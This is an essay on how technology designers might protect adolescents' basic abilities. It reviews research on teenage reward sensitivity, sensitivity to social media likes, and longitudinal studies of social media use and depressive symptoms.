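The main reply to these objections is to protect the abilities that a person will need for almost any life, and leave the choice of life to her. John Rawls used a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he listed things that rational people would want whatever else they wanted, such as liberties and income. For a young person growing up with AI systems, four abilities have a strong claim to be on the list:

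- Attention: she needs to stay with one thing long enough to learn it or enjoy it properly, whether that is a guitar piece, a prayer or an engine.
- Self-control: she needs to carry out a plan when something more tempting is available, including a plan to rest.
- Reasoning: she needs to compare options, notice when someone is misleading her and change her mind for good reasons.
- Close relationships: she needs to be able to make friends, disagree with them and make up afterwards. Most lives depend on other people, and friends who know her well can tell her when she is making a mistake.

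Philosophers who write about an open future have focused on reasoning. Allen Buchanan and colleagues, whom Millum quotes, ask parents to give children the capacity for "reasoned and critical deliberation" about a plan of life. The other three abilities also belong on the list, because someone who can reason well about a plan gains little if they cannot keep to it.

This reply avoids much of the trouble with counting options. A girl who learns to concentrate by playing chess has not preserved the option of playing the violin, but she can use that concentration if she later takes it up. A designer also does not need to forecast her adult tastes, because whether she becomes a player or a listener, she will want to be able to decide how to spend an evening and then spend it that way.

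The list is less neutral than it looks, because it favours lives in which people can examine and revise their aims. Some religious communities value obedience above critical reasoning, and a child who learns to question arguments may question theirs. Someone who wants to live as a hermit needs few friends. Defenders of the list have to admit this bias, but they can add that a person with these abilities may still choose obedience or solitude, whereas someone raised without them would find it much harder to choose independence or company.

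Millum worries instead that a right to develop basic capacities is too widely accepted to settle any serious dispute. That may be true of philosophers' disputes about parents, but it is less true of software, because a company can agree that children should learn to concentrate and still rank the videos it shows them by a score that doesn't measure concentration.

Designers also have to decide how much of each ability is enough. If they tried to maximise self-control, they could turn every free afternoon into training, and Gheaus's case for the value of an unsettled childhood is a reason not to do that. A more reasonable aim is a threshold, where a young person reaches adulthood able to run her own life. This leaves plenty of time for entertainment such as comedy.

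### What a designer can know about the 14-year-old

A designer cannot know whether the 14-year-old should become a guitarist, or whether she would be happier playing or listening. Nor can the designer know which religion, politics or career she should choose. If the designer made the video service replace her comedy with guitar lessons, believing that musicians lead better lives, the designer would be choosing a life for her.

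Some needs are common to almost all 14-year-olds. They need sleep. As adults, they will have to make arguments that other people can follow, and to stop doing one thing when they have decided to do another. They will probably want control over their private conversations and pictures from when they were 14. Permanent steps are the easiest cases, because a designer can delay them without guessing who a user will become. For example, a user who still wants to publish a confession at 18 can do it then.

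The history paragraph is a harder case. The designer knows that the student needs to learn to reason, and that schools set essays partly for that purpose, but not whether writing this paragraph matters. She may have already written three essays that week and be stuck on the opening of a fourth, or she may not have written one since September. The designer also doesn't know how much writing adults will do for themselves by the time she is 30. She will still need to judge whether an argument is good, whatever happens to essays, so the designer has a better reason to protect that ability than to make sure she writes her own opening paragraphs.

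The designer can infer even less from her afternoon of comedy. She may have been resting after a difficult day, and she may have laughed at the same clips with a friend. Her future self would object if the service had made it harder for her to stop when she wanted to, especially if it had done so on most afternoons for years, but she would have no general complaint against comedy.

A company may be the wrong party to act as a young user's trustee, even where its designers know what she needs. The law generally forbids trustees to profit from their position without permission, and a video service earns money from the viewing hours it would have to limit. Bandman distinguishes trustees, who often have wide discretion, from guardians, who have much less and must only keep safe what belongs to someone else. The guardian's narrower role suits a company better. The company could have firm duties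 not to damage a young user's sleep, attention or privacy, but no general authority to decide what is good for her.

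## Whether adolescents' choices are a weaker guide to their interests

Even a guardian with narrow duties needs to know how far to trust a young user's choices. If a 14-year-old's choices served her interests about as well as a 34-year-old's served his, a company that limited her feed but not his would have to explain the difference. Many people who favour special rules for adolescents justify them by saying that young brains have higher reward sensitivity, which is how strongly a person's behaviour and mood respond to rewards, including approval from others.

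### The dual-systems model

Researchers proposed the dual-systems model around 2008 to explain why teenagers take risks. *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking* (Strang, Chein and Steinberg, 2013) describes two brain networks. A reward network, mainly in the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, responds to incentives and emotion. A control network, mainly in the lateral prefrontal, parietal and anterior cingulate cortices, supports planning and restraint. The reward network becomes more reactive around puberty, while the control network matures slowly. As a result, teenagers in their middle teens are strongly attracted to rewards while their capacity for restraint is still developing.

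Average behaviour broadly fits this picture. In a large study of people aged 10 to 30, which Strang and colleagues cite, the appetite for new and exciting experiences peaked in the middle teens, and rewards influenced play in a gambling task most at about the same ages. In *The dual systems model*, Shulman, Smith and colleagues (2016) reviewed later studies and put the peak in reward sensitivity in the late teens, with self-control rising steadily into the early twenties. They support the model but call it "admittedly an oversimplification".

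The psychologists Jennifer Pfeifer and Nicholas Allen objected in 2012 that few studies had connected these brain changes to what teenagers do outside the laboratory. Strang and colleagues replied that scanning studies were too small to find such connections. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a strong correlation of 0.5 under a strict statistical test, researchers need about 60 participants, and most studies of development had fewer than 40 in each age group. The small samples explain why the evidence was missing, but they don't show that the brain changes are connected to teenagers' behavior outside the laboratory.

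Meisel, Fosco and colleagues (2019) found a more basic problem in *Mind the gap*. The model predicts risky behaviour from the gap between reward and control, but most studies never measured that gap. Many tested only whether each trait predicted an outcome such as drinking after allowing for the other, which both could do even if the gap made no difference. Researchers also used the same tests, such as choosing between a small payment now and a larger one later, sometimes to measure the reward system and sometimes to measure control. Such inconsistent measurement makes it hard to say what result would count against the model.

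### How much adolescents differ from one another

An average curve can hide people who follow quite different paths. Meeus, Vollebergh and colleagues (2021), in *On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk*, used survey data on 7,558 Americans, collected every two years between the ages of 12 and 25. Three questions measured impulse control, such as whether respondents got into trouble by acting without thinking. Three more measured sensation seeking, such as whether they enjoyed taking risks. The answers, scored from 1 to 4, fell into three patterns:

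| Pattern | Share of sample | Control at the start | Sensation seeking at the start | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensation seeking higher throughout | 31% | 2.23 | 2.99 | Gap narrows |
| Control higher throughout | About 32% | 2.64 | 2.27 | Gap widens |
| Control pulls ahead late | 37% | 2.78 | 2.76 | Control clearly higher from the late teens |

The dual-systems model predicts that sensation seeking will exceed self-control in the middle teens and fall below it by early adulthood. None of the three groups followed this pattern. The group with higher sensation seeking smoked, drank and used cannabis the most, as the model predicts, but it also had the least self-control, so its members might have taken more risks even if the gap between sensation seeking and self-control didn't matter.

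One weakness of the comparison is that equal scores on two different sets of questions do not show that two traits are equally strong. Still, the differences between groups are large and lasting. A 14-year-old with strong self-control may have more of it than many adults.

More recent studies also give the model mixed support. Zhao, Milecki and colleagues (2025), in *Socioemotional and Executive Control Mismatch in Adolescence*, analysed up to nine years of brain scans and psychological tests from 633 people who were 12 to 21 at the start. Among the 238 who went on to drink heavily, two of three socioemotional scores were already raised before they began, while none of the four control scores differed until afterwards. This fits the idea that the emotional side develops ahead of control, but the two raised scores mostly reflected anxiety, low mood, friends' misbehaviour and reactions to stress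 rather than an attraction to rewards. *The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions* (2025), a systematic review, includes studies of laboratory decisions involving rewards or emotion. Four found that decisions got worse with puberty, as the model predicts, two found the opposite and three found no effect.

The model remains popular in policy debates. Garg, Siriudomsait and Chidiac (2026), in *Aligning social media design with adolescent brain development*, use it to argue that platforms should loosen their limits in stages as users grow up. They acknowledge that individual differences make it hard to set ages that suit everyone, and that their curves of reward sensitivity and control are a sketch, not fitted to a single dataset.

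### A model of posting for likes

Most of this research relies on questionnaires, scans or laboratory games. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, instead used ordinary social media records to estimate how people respond to rewards. They adapted a reinforcement learning model, which describes how a person or animal adjusts its behaviour after each reward. Earlier researchers had used the same theory to explain how often rats press a lever for food. In the adapted model, the behaviour is how long a user waits before posting again, and the reward is the number of likes.

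The model draws each waiting time τ at random from an exponential distribution with this average:

average wait = e^(policyₜ − α × R̄ₜ)

The policy is a number that represents the user's current posting habit, and a higher policy means longer waits. R̄ is the user's running estimate of how rewarding posting has been. After post number t receives Rₜ likes, the model calculates how far the result was better or worse than expected:

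δₜ = Rₜ − C/τₜ − R̄ₜ × τₜ

C is how much effort posting costs this user, and dividing it by τ makes posts in quick succession more costly. The last term is the cost of waiting, since a user who waits longer misses the likes that another post could have earned. The result, δ, is called the prediction error, and it changes both the habit and the estimate:

policyₜ₊₁ = policyₜ + α × (τₜ − τₜ₋₁) × δₜ

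R̄ₜ₊₁ = R̄ₜ + α × δₜ

The learning rate, α, sets the size of both changes, so it serves as a measure of sensitivity to likes.

As an invented example, suppose the 14-year-old posts clips of her guitar playing. She waited three days before posting her previous clip and two days before posting her latest. Her effort cost C is 4, and her R̄ is 3 likes a day. If the latest clip gets 10 likes, δ = 10 − 4/2 − 3 × 2 = 2. The shorter wait was followed by a better result than expected, so her policy falls by 2α and R̄ rises by 2α, and both changes shorten her next wait on average. If the clip gets only 5 likes, δ is −3. Her policy then rises by 3α and R̄ falls by 3α, so she will tend to wait longer. In either case, both changes would be 44% larger for a user whose learning rate is 44% higher.

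Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to more than a million posts from about 4,200 people on Instagram and three hobby forums. For about 70% of the Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. Those users posted again about 18% sooner, or roughly eight hours, when the estimated reward rate was high. The researchers also sorted users from all four sites into four profiles, one of which hardly responded to likes.

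To test whether likes cause faster posting, researchers had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes and gave them more likes in one half of the session than in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when they received fewer likes. However, the social media records were anonymous, so the researchers could not compare age groups.

### Comparing adolescents with adults

*Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) compared adolescents with adults by fitting the same model to 1.7 million Instagram posts by 7,718 adolescents, with estimated ages of 13 to 19, and 8,895 adults in their thirties. The average learning rate was 44% higher in the adolescents, at about 0.0009 against 0.0006. The estimated effort of posting did not differ significantly between the groups, so the higher learning rate does not seem to be explained by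 young people finding it easier to post.

A 44% difference sounds large, but the effect size, d, was only 0.08. This means that the two averages were 8% of a standard deviation apart. If learning rates followed normal distributions with equal spread, the chance that a randomly chosen adolescent would be more sensitive than a randomly chosen adult would be:

Φ(0.08/√2) ≈ 0.52

Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. A guess that the adolescent is the more sensitive of the pair would be right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

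Both figures can be true because people vary so much. If a gap of 0.0003 is 8% of a standard deviation, the standard deviation must be close to 0.004, about four times the adolescents' average. Learning rates cannot fall below zero, so most users must have low rates and a few must have very high ones. The distributions are therefore far from normal, so 52% is only a rough estimate.

The effect size, d, may also be too low. When da Silva Pinho and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, the estimated learning rates correlated only weakly with the true ones (r = 0.18), although the method did detect the difference between groups. This noise widens the spread of the estimates and makes d smaller. Separately, the groups had different audiences. The adolescents received about 208 likes per post and the adults 97, and the researchers note that adults may care less about likes if fewer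 of the people they know are on Instagram. The data are also old, from October 2014 to March 2015.

Da Silva Pinho and colleagues point out that an adolescent whose learning rate brings her back sooner after a popular post will also lose interest sooner when the likes stop. This could protect her from a service that no longer rewards her. It could also lead her to stop making guitar clips, which she enjoyed, because two of them went unnoticed.

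### What happened when the likes dropped

The researchers also expected adolescents' moods to swing more. They treated mood, m, as a running average of prediction errors:

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + η × (δₜ − mₜ)

The parameter η sets how quickly mood follows the latest result. In simulations with the same η for both age groups but different learning rates, the adolescents' moods rose and fell more as likes changed.

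Da Silva Pinho and colleagues then tested the prediction on 92 people aged 16 to 20 and 102 aged 30 to 40. Participants scrolled through a feed of memes and could post one from a set of six whenever they wanted. The likes came from 40 people who had rated the memes earlier. For the first seven minutes the available memes had 28 to 34 likes, and for the next seven they had 6 to 18. After the drop in likes, the younger group's mood fell by an average of 5.96 points on a scale from 1 to 100, and the older group's by 2.71. By the end, the younger group felt 5.26 points worse than before the experiment, while the older group felt 1.19 points better.

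The change in likes had no detectable effect on how fast either group posted, although the researchers had expected adolescents to slow down more than adults when likes became scarce. Adolescents posted less often than adults throughout. All participants had the half with more likes first, so boredom may explain part of the fall in mood, especially if younger people tired of the memes faster. The experiment supports a difference of about three points in mood, but it does not show that this difference changes what adolescents do.

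The third part of the work was an exploratory imaging study of 96 people aged 18 to 24, who also shared their Instagram histories. The researchers used machine learning on usable data from 76 participants to look for brain regions whose volume helped predict the learning rate. They found several, including the amygdala and the putamen. Amygdala volume also helped predict social anxiety and problematic social media use. Because the study included nobody under 18 and no older adults for comparison, it cannot show that brain development causes the age difference.

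### When sensitivity to approval helps

Likes seem to engage the brain's reward system. *Beyond problematic social media use and the brain* (2025), a review, describes two experiments in which adolescents and young adults used a simulated feed in a scanner. Both giving and receiving likes was associated with activity in reward regions such as the nucleus accumbens. But these regions also respond to many things that are good for people, including acceptance by friends. *Momentary Peer Acceptance* (Ryan, Curby and colleagues, 2026) followed 72 adolescents for 28 days and found that they felt better at moments when peers accepted them.

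A strong response to approval may even make social media more pleasant. Politte-Corn, Pegg and colleagues (2024) had adolescents aged 14 to 17 play a game in which supposed peers voted to keep them on an island or send them home. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brains' response to each vote. For a week, 145 participants also answered text messages, up to seven times a day, about what they were doing and how they felt.

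Participants with a weak brain response to acceptance reported less positive mood when using social media, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Those with a strong response showed no clear drop. The researchers suggest that sensitivity to approval may make bad experiences online less upsetting, or that a weak response may stop people from enjoying the good ones. The pattern held only for mood reported at the same moment as social media use, and in an exploratory analysis it appeared only in girls. About two-thirds of the participants had depression or a mother with a history of it, so the result may not apply to teenagers in general.

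Politte-Corn and colleagues also describe an imaging study by Maza and colleagues. Adolescents whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded strongly to the faces of popular classmates felt more positive on days when they used social media more. Those whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded strongly to the faces of unpopular classmates felt more negative on such days. The relationship between social media use and a teenager's mood may therefore depend as much on what she is sensitive to as on how sensitive she is.

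Sensitivity to rejection looks less helpful. *Neural sensitivity to peer rejection predicts depressive symptoms and daily mood* (Kim, Treves and colleagues, 2026) reports this result in 179 adolescents, most of whom had or had once had depression. But low sensitivity to rewards is generally no safer than high sensitivity. *Multiple dimensions of reward-sensitivity and cognitive control relate to psychopathology* (2026) cites research linking high reward sensitivity to drug problems and risk-taking, and low sensitivity to social anxiety and a form of depression in which people lose the ability to enjoy things.

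Some of this sensitivity may come from the services themselves. The review *Navigating the Algorithm* (2026) describes a three-year imaging study in which the brain's response to expected social feedback declined with age in adolescents who did not habitually check social media, but developed differently in those who did. If the checking caused the difference, researchers who compare today's teenagers with adults are partly measuring the effects of social media. But teenagers who were already developing differently may have checked more, and other studies have found no effect of screen use on how the brain is organised.

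### From sensitivity to poor choices

Suppose that adolescents do respond somewhat more strongly to rewards than adults. Their choices could still serve them just as well. A teenager who longs for applause may practise for the school concert harder than an adult would. Strang and colleagues, who defend the dual-systems model, call this responsiveness "neither inherently maladaptive nor inherently adaptive". It leads some people to drugs and others to work hard at school. Anyone who wants to conclude that adolescents' choices are a weaker guide to their interests needs four more premises:

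1. Reward sensitivity changes what adolescents choose, as well as how they feel.
2. The rewards on offer draw them away from their developing interests.
3. They lack the self-control to correct for this in the situations where they choose.
4. Their choices end up worse than adults' choices by enough to justify treating them differently.

The evidence that sensitivity to likes changes adolescents' choices is partial. Their Instagram records show a stronger link between likes and the timing of posts than adults' records do, but in the experiment only their moods differed. Both studies also concern posting, whereas the 14-year-old spent her afternoon watching comedy and asking an assistant for a paragraph, and received no likes for either. An assistant that praises her ideas might work as a source of approval, but studies of likes can't show whether it does.

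Whether rewards draw adolescents away from their interests depends on the product. A feed ranked by watch time may reward what a teenager needs, but only by chance. If her friends applaud clips of her practising, a high learning rate will help her to practise. Removing autoplay or hiding like counts might make her choices a better guide to her interests, even though her brain would be the same.

The premise about self-control has the best support, at least on average, because most studies find that self-control keeps growing through the teens. *Neurodevelopmental justice* (2026), a review of adolescents' criminal responsibility, reports that maturity often lags behind reasoning ability, especially when teenagers are emotionally aroused or with peers. It also cautions that differences in brain development do not translate directly into behaviour. The premise is therefore more plausible for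 a reply in a heated group chat than for a practice plan made over breakfast. It also fits some teenagers much better than others, as the three patterns in the American survey show.

The last premise has the weakest support. Adults respond to likes too, and the measured difference in learning rates between age groups is much smaller than the differences within each group. Da Silva Pinho and colleagues measured posting and mood, neither of which shows whether a choice served the person who made it. Meeus and colleagues recorded substance use, which is more relevant because it can damage a person's interests. But the group with high sensation seeking still used more at 25, which suggests a lasting difference between people more than a passing stage.

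A direct test would compare how adolescents' and adults' choices turn out for them. Researchers could ask both groups, some months later, whether they were glad they had spent those hours on a feed. They would also need measures that do not depend on participants' own judgment, such as sleep or progress towards a stated goal, because the feed may have influenced that judgment.

On current evidence, designers have more reason to distrust choices made under certain conditions than to distrust adolescents' choices in general. A choice made while like counts are visible and friends are watching deserves less weight than a wish the same person states calmly and repeats the next day. This is also true of adults, though perhaps a little less so.

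Age is also a crude proxy for sensitivity. Lindström and colleagues suggest fitting their model to each person's posting record and tailoring help to the result. The estimates are still too noisy to use for an individual teenager. If they improved, a company could also use them to find the users most likely to return for a few extra likes.

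## What longitudinal studies of social media show

If social media works against young people's developing interests, some of the damage should show up later in how they feel. Researchers have tested this by surveying the same adolescents repeatedly over months or years. One study followed more than 25,000 English pupils and found that those whose social media use rose had no more symptoms of anxiety or depression a year later. Another used the same statistical model on nearly 12,000 American children and found that a rise in use did predict more symptoms. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from differences in what researchers measured, whom they studied and for how long.

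### Why researchers follow the same people

A single survey can show only that heavy users feel worse on average. At the start of the study, the correlation between hours of use and symptoms among the English girls was 0.24. Social media may have made some of them anxious, but anxious girls may also go online for reassurance, and trouble at home could lead to both anxiety and heavy use.

Repeated surveys of the same children show whether social media use or worry came first, but not whether one caused the other. If shy children always use social media more and worry more than others, their use at 12 will predict their worry at 13 even if neither affects the other. Researchers therefore look for a within-person effect, a link between changes in one person's behaviour and later changes in that same person. For example, they test whether a girl feels worse after a year of unusually heavy use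 than after a year of lighter use. Her shyness is the same in both years, so it cannot explain any difference.

### The random-intercept cross-lagged panel model

Most researchers who look for within-person effects over several years use the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. A panel is a group of people surveyed repeatedly, and the random intercept is each person's usual level of a variable. "Cross-lagged" means that the model uses each variable to predict the other at the next survey.

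As *Testing for Within × Within and Between × Within Moderation* explains, the model begins by splitting every measurement into parts:

hours of use = group average + personal level + deviation

symptoms = group average + personal level + deviation

The group average can change from one survey to the next. The personal level is how far someone usually is above or below that average, and the model treats it as fixed. The deviation is what remains. Suppose a year group averages three hours a day and one girl usually spends an hour more than that. If she reports five and a half hours this year, her deviation is an hour and a half.

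The model then predicts next year's deviations from this year's:

next symptom deviation = a × symptom deviation + b × use deviation + error

next use deviation = c × use deviation + d × symptom deviation + error

The numbers a and c measure how much of an unusual year carries over into the next. The argument about harm is mostly about b, the effect of extra use on later symptoms. The number d measures the reverse, the effect of low mood on later use. In an invented example, if a is 0.3, b is 0.02 and the girl's symptoms are 0.2 points above her usual level, the model predicts that next year they will be 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 1.5 = 0.09 points above it. Her extra use accounts for 0.03 of that. Researchers often report b in a standardised form, β, the change in standard deviations of symptoms for a rise of one standard deviation in use.

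*Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* points out that the model needs at least three surveys, because two are too few to separate a person's usual level from a passing change. Its great advantage is that it adjusts for anything about a person that stays the same and has a constant influence. This includes things nobody measured, according to *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models*.

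The model cannot adjust for influences that change. If a girl falls out with her friends in spring, she may spend the summer on her phone and feel low in autumn, and her low mood will then look like an effect of the phone. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022), in *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, list other conditions for treating b as cause and effect. The measurements must contain no error, the gap between surveys must suit the effect, and the effect must be linear. Statisticians also disagree about the model. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* cites work suggesting that the stable personal levels can be partly illusory, and that small samples with fewer than four surveys give unstable results.

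The model also misses constant harm. If a girl has spent four hours a day on social media since she was 11, and it has made her miserable throughout, her misery is part of her personal level and does not affect b. If social media has lowered the mood of a whole year group, including pupils who rarely use it, that effect goes into the group average.

### Opposite results in Manchester and the United States

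*How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other* (Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025) used yearly surveys of 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester from 2021 to 2023. Their average age at the start was 12 years and 7 months. The pupils reported how many hours they spent on social media on a normal weekday and answered ten questions about feelings such as worry.

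Pupils who generally used social media more also generally had more symptoms, with a correlation of 0.27 for girls and 0.12 for boys. In most of the surveys, pupils who were using it more than usual for them also had slightly more symptoms than usual. But using it more than usual in one year did not predict more symptoms the next year. Among girls, an extra hour a day predicted a change of −0.001 points in the next year's symptom score, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.009 to 0.006. Girls' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.42, so even the largest increase in that range is less than 2% of a standard deviation. Symptoms did not predict later use either.

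Cheng and colleagues also separated active use, such as chatting and posting, from passive scrolling, but this changed the results little. The only new link between use and later symptoms was in boys, who had fewer symptoms in 2022 if they had scrolled more than usual in 2021.

*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) fitted the same kind of model to four yearly surveys of 11,876 American children, who were 9 or 10 at the start. At first the children averaged only about seven minutes of social media a day, and extra use did not predict symptoms a year later. Over the next two years it did, with a β of 0.07 and then 0.09. The larger figure amounts to less than a quarter of a point on a scale where the average child scored 1.7. Symptoms never predicted later use. Children who generally used social media more did not generally have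 more symptoms, which is the reverse of the Manchester pattern.

The American children were younger, and the effect appeared between about 11 and 13, whereas the Manchester pupils were already nearly 13 at their first survey. Average use among the 11-year-olds was still under 15 minutes, so for many of them a year of unusually heavy use may have been the year they opened their first account. The Manchester pupils also reported their own symptoms, while parents and other caregivers reported the American children's. A parent can miss sadness that a child hides, and a parent who dislikes the phone may be quicker to notice a bad mood.

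### Comparing heavy users with light users

Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, argue that within-person results are hard to turn into policy because a government considering a limit on use may want to know how heavy users turn out compared with light users. They studied 1,195 young people in Melbourne whom researchers had surveyed every year since 2012, when they were about 9.

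They first fitted a model that predicts each person's chance of high depressive symptoms from social media use a year earlier and from previous symptoms, bullying, parental support, sleep, exercise and family background. They then used the model to predict everyone's chance twice, once as if they all used social media for under an hour a day and once as if they all used it for more than two hours. Finally, they averaged each set of predictions and subtracted one average from the other.

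The heavier use was associated with 6.3 more cases per 100 people (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9). Together with the reported risk ratio of 1.29, that implies roughly 28 cases per 100, compared with 22. The differences were largest when use was measured at ages 12 to 13, with 10.8 more cases per 100 among girls and 7.2 among boys, though the interval for girls ran from 2.7 to 18.9. The overall result for anxiety was inconclusive.

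*Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* (Shen, Girela-Serrano and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from SCAMP, a London study of mobile phones and adolescent health. The 2,350 participants reported their social network use at age 11 to 12 and their symptoms at 13 to 15. Compared with pupils who spent half an hour or less a day on social networks, those who spent more than three hours had an odds ratio of 1.47 for more severe depressive symptoms and 1.70 for clinically significant ones. An odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. If 13 of every 100 light users had clinically significant symptoms, an odds ratio of 1.70 would mean that about 20 of every 100 heavy users would too.

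Shen and colleagues suggest a possible threshold at three hours, because they found no clear increase in risk below it. A gradual rise fits the data almost as well. The odds ratio for one to two hours was 1.12, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.42, and symptoms also rose with use when the researchers treated time as continuous.

Sleep may explain part of the link. Short sleep, trouble falling asleep and disturbed nights together accounted for about half of the association between social media use and the severity of depressive symptoms. However, the pupils reported their sleep and social media use in the same survey, so some may have gone online because they could not sleep.

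Both studies compare different people with each other, and the researchers could adjust only for what they measured. In London, adjusting for background and earlier emotional problems lowered the odds ratio from 1.80 to 1.47, and adjusting for more factors might have lowered it further. The London researchers had no direct measure of bullying or of mental illness in the family. In Melbourne, 79% of participants had missing answers in at least one of the eleven surveys, and the researchers used statistical methods to fill them in.

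Over a longer period the link may almost disappear. Tsomokos (2025), in *Adolescent social media use and psychiatric outcomes*, analysed data on 8,913 people from a British birth cohort. How often they visited social networks at 11 had almost no total effect on their distress at 17. There were tiny indirect links through later bedtimes (standardised size 0.010), a poorer view of their own looks (0.012) and distrust of other people (0.004).

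### Ages of greater sensitivity

Orben and colleagues tested whether social media matters more at some ages. They fitted the random-intercept model to yearly British surveys of 17,409 people aged 10 to 21, and let the effect of use on life satisfaction differ by age and sex. Higher use than expected predicted lower satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 to 15, and both sexes at 19. A 12-year-old girl who moved up one band of use, for example from under an hour to between one and three hours, could expect to score 0.14 points lower on a seven-point scale. There was no clear effect at most other ages. Lower satisfaction also predicted slightly more use at every age.

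The researchers tested 22 combinations of age and sex and found seven significant results, where chance alone would produce about one. Some of the sensitivity is therefore probably real, but the exact ages are less certain. The researchers suggested that puberty, which girls reach earlier, might explain the sensitivity at younger ages, and that leaving home might explain the sensitivity at 19, but they had no data to test either idea. The surveys ran from 2011 to 2018 and covered time spent "chatting or interacting with friends", which is quite different from watching a video feed.

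Later work supports greater risk in early adolescence more than it supports the particular ages in the British data. Nagata and colleagues found their effects between 11 and 13. In Melbourne the risks were largest at 12 to 13 for both girls and boys, and Vijayakumar and colleagues note that several earlier studies found no differences by age. The Manchester girls were inside the sensitive period at their first survey, yet their social media use did not predict later symptoms. Even if the British ages are right, they are awkward for lawmakers because, as *Conceptualizing age‐appropriate social media to support children's digital futures* points out, they would imply different age limits for girls and boys.

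### One hundred evenings

Daily diaries can show day-to-day changes that yearly surveys miss. In *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025) had 479 Dutch adolescents aged 14 to 18 fill in a short diary every evening for 100 days in 2023. The adolescents entered the time they had spent on their three main platforms, and the researchers told them to take these figures from their phones' records. They also rated, from 0 to 100, how happy they had been that day, how satisfied with themselves and how close to their friends. The researchers collected 44,211 diaries.

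On days when participants used social media more than usual, all three ratings were slightly lower (β from −0.06 to −0.09). By a rough calculation from the published averages, about an hour and a half of extra use was associated with a drop in happiness of a little over one point out of 100.

With so many days per person, the researchers could also estimate a separate effect for each adolescent. They treated anything between −0.05 and 0.05 as no effect. For happiness, the effect was negative in 64% of participants, positive in 11% and absent in the rest. The platforms also differed:

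| Platform | Happiness | Satisfaction with oneself | Closeness to friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| YouTube | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Instagram | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Snapchat | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| WhatsApp | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The platforms with negative effects rely heavily on recommenders, while people use Snapchat and WhatsApp mostly to message people they know. That fits the idea that feeds do more damage than conversation. But participants reported their use and their feelings on the same evening, so the day's events may simply have influenced both. A girl who spends Saturday with friends will message them to arrange it and feel close to them afterwards. If her plans fall through, she may watch TikTok all afternoon and feel lonely, but the videos may not have caused the loneliness.

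An earlier diary study that van der Wal and colleagues cite found more balanced effects. Social media lowered wellbeing in 28% of adolescents, raised it in 26% and had little or no effect on the others. That study combined Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp, whose effects may have cancelled out. It also asked participants about the past hour several times a day, whereas people looking back in the evening may remember the worst moments best or notice harm that they did not feel at the time.

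### Compulsive use

Researchers use the term "problematic social media use" for use that a person struggles to control, such as when a girl who spends three hours a day on social media has tried to stop and failed. Another girl may spend the same amount of time but be able to stop when she wants to. Researchers measure problematic use with questions about craving, loss of control and conflict with the rest of life.

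For *Bidirectional Longitudinal Associations Between Problematic Social Media Use and Emotional Symptoms* (2026), Remondi, La Tona and colleagues surveyed 1,562 Italian adolescents, about 16 years old on average, three times over a year. They used the random-intercept model and found effects in both directions. When someone's use became more problematic than usual, their emotional symptoms were higher six months later (β = 0.16). When their symptoms rose, their use became more problematic (β about 0.18). A teenager who goes online to escape a bad mood could therefore feel worse afterwards and go online again.

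These effects are about twice as large as those for time spent on social media in the American study, but the questionnaire may exaggerate them. One item is about using social media to forget personal problems, so people with more problems will tend to score higher. The questions also cover the past year, but the surveys were only six months apart, so answers in June partly describe the months before the previous December. This makes it harder to tell what came first. Among earlier studies with the same model, one found effects in both directions between problematic use and anxiety in students, and another found none in adults.

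### Why the results differ

Most participants estimated their own hours from memory. Random mistakes make a real effect look smaller, because they blur the difference between heavy and light users. Other mistakes can make it look larger. If feeling low leads a pupil to overestimate her time on her phone, her reported use will rise with her symptoms even if her actual hours have not changed.

The length of follow-up also affects which harms a study can detect. A cruel comment may ruin an evening but leave no trace a year later, so the diary study could detect it when the Manchester study could not. But a harm that builds up through years of lost sleep might be too small to notice from one day to the next.

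Total time also combines experiences that have little in common, and a teenager can have a bad one in a short session or avoid them in a long one. Cheng and colleagues describe a study in which hours on social media did not predict adolescents' suicidal thoughts. Adolescents were more likely to have such thoughts on days with more bad experiences online than usual, and less likely on days with more good ones. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* (2026) found that early adolescents' emotional reactions to comparing themselves with people who seemed better off predicted rising depressive symptoms, while their social media use did not.

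### Two readings of a small average

Some researchers, including the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge, argue that social media is a main cause of rising mental illness among the young. Others, including the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, think its effect is negligible. They disagree partly about what counts as a small effect. Nagata and colleagues follow a guideline under which a β of 0.03 is small, 0.07 is medium and 0.12 is large, based on the effects psychologists typically find in this kind of study. Cheng and colleagues report the same guideline but interpret their results by a stricter rule, under which anything below 0.10 is probably meaningless because unrelated things often correlate that strongly in large surveys. The American result of 0.09 is therefore a medium effect under the guideline but probably meaningless under the stricter rule.

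A small average effect may hide serious harm to a few teenagers. If social media lowered the wellbeing of one teenager in ten by half a standard deviation and did nothing to the other nine, the average effect would be 0.05 standard deviations, the same as if it had lowered everyone's wellbeing by 0.05. Small risks also add up across a population. If the Melbourne link is causal, cutting 300 pupils' social media use from over two hours a day to under one would mean about 19 fewer with high depressive symptoms a year later.

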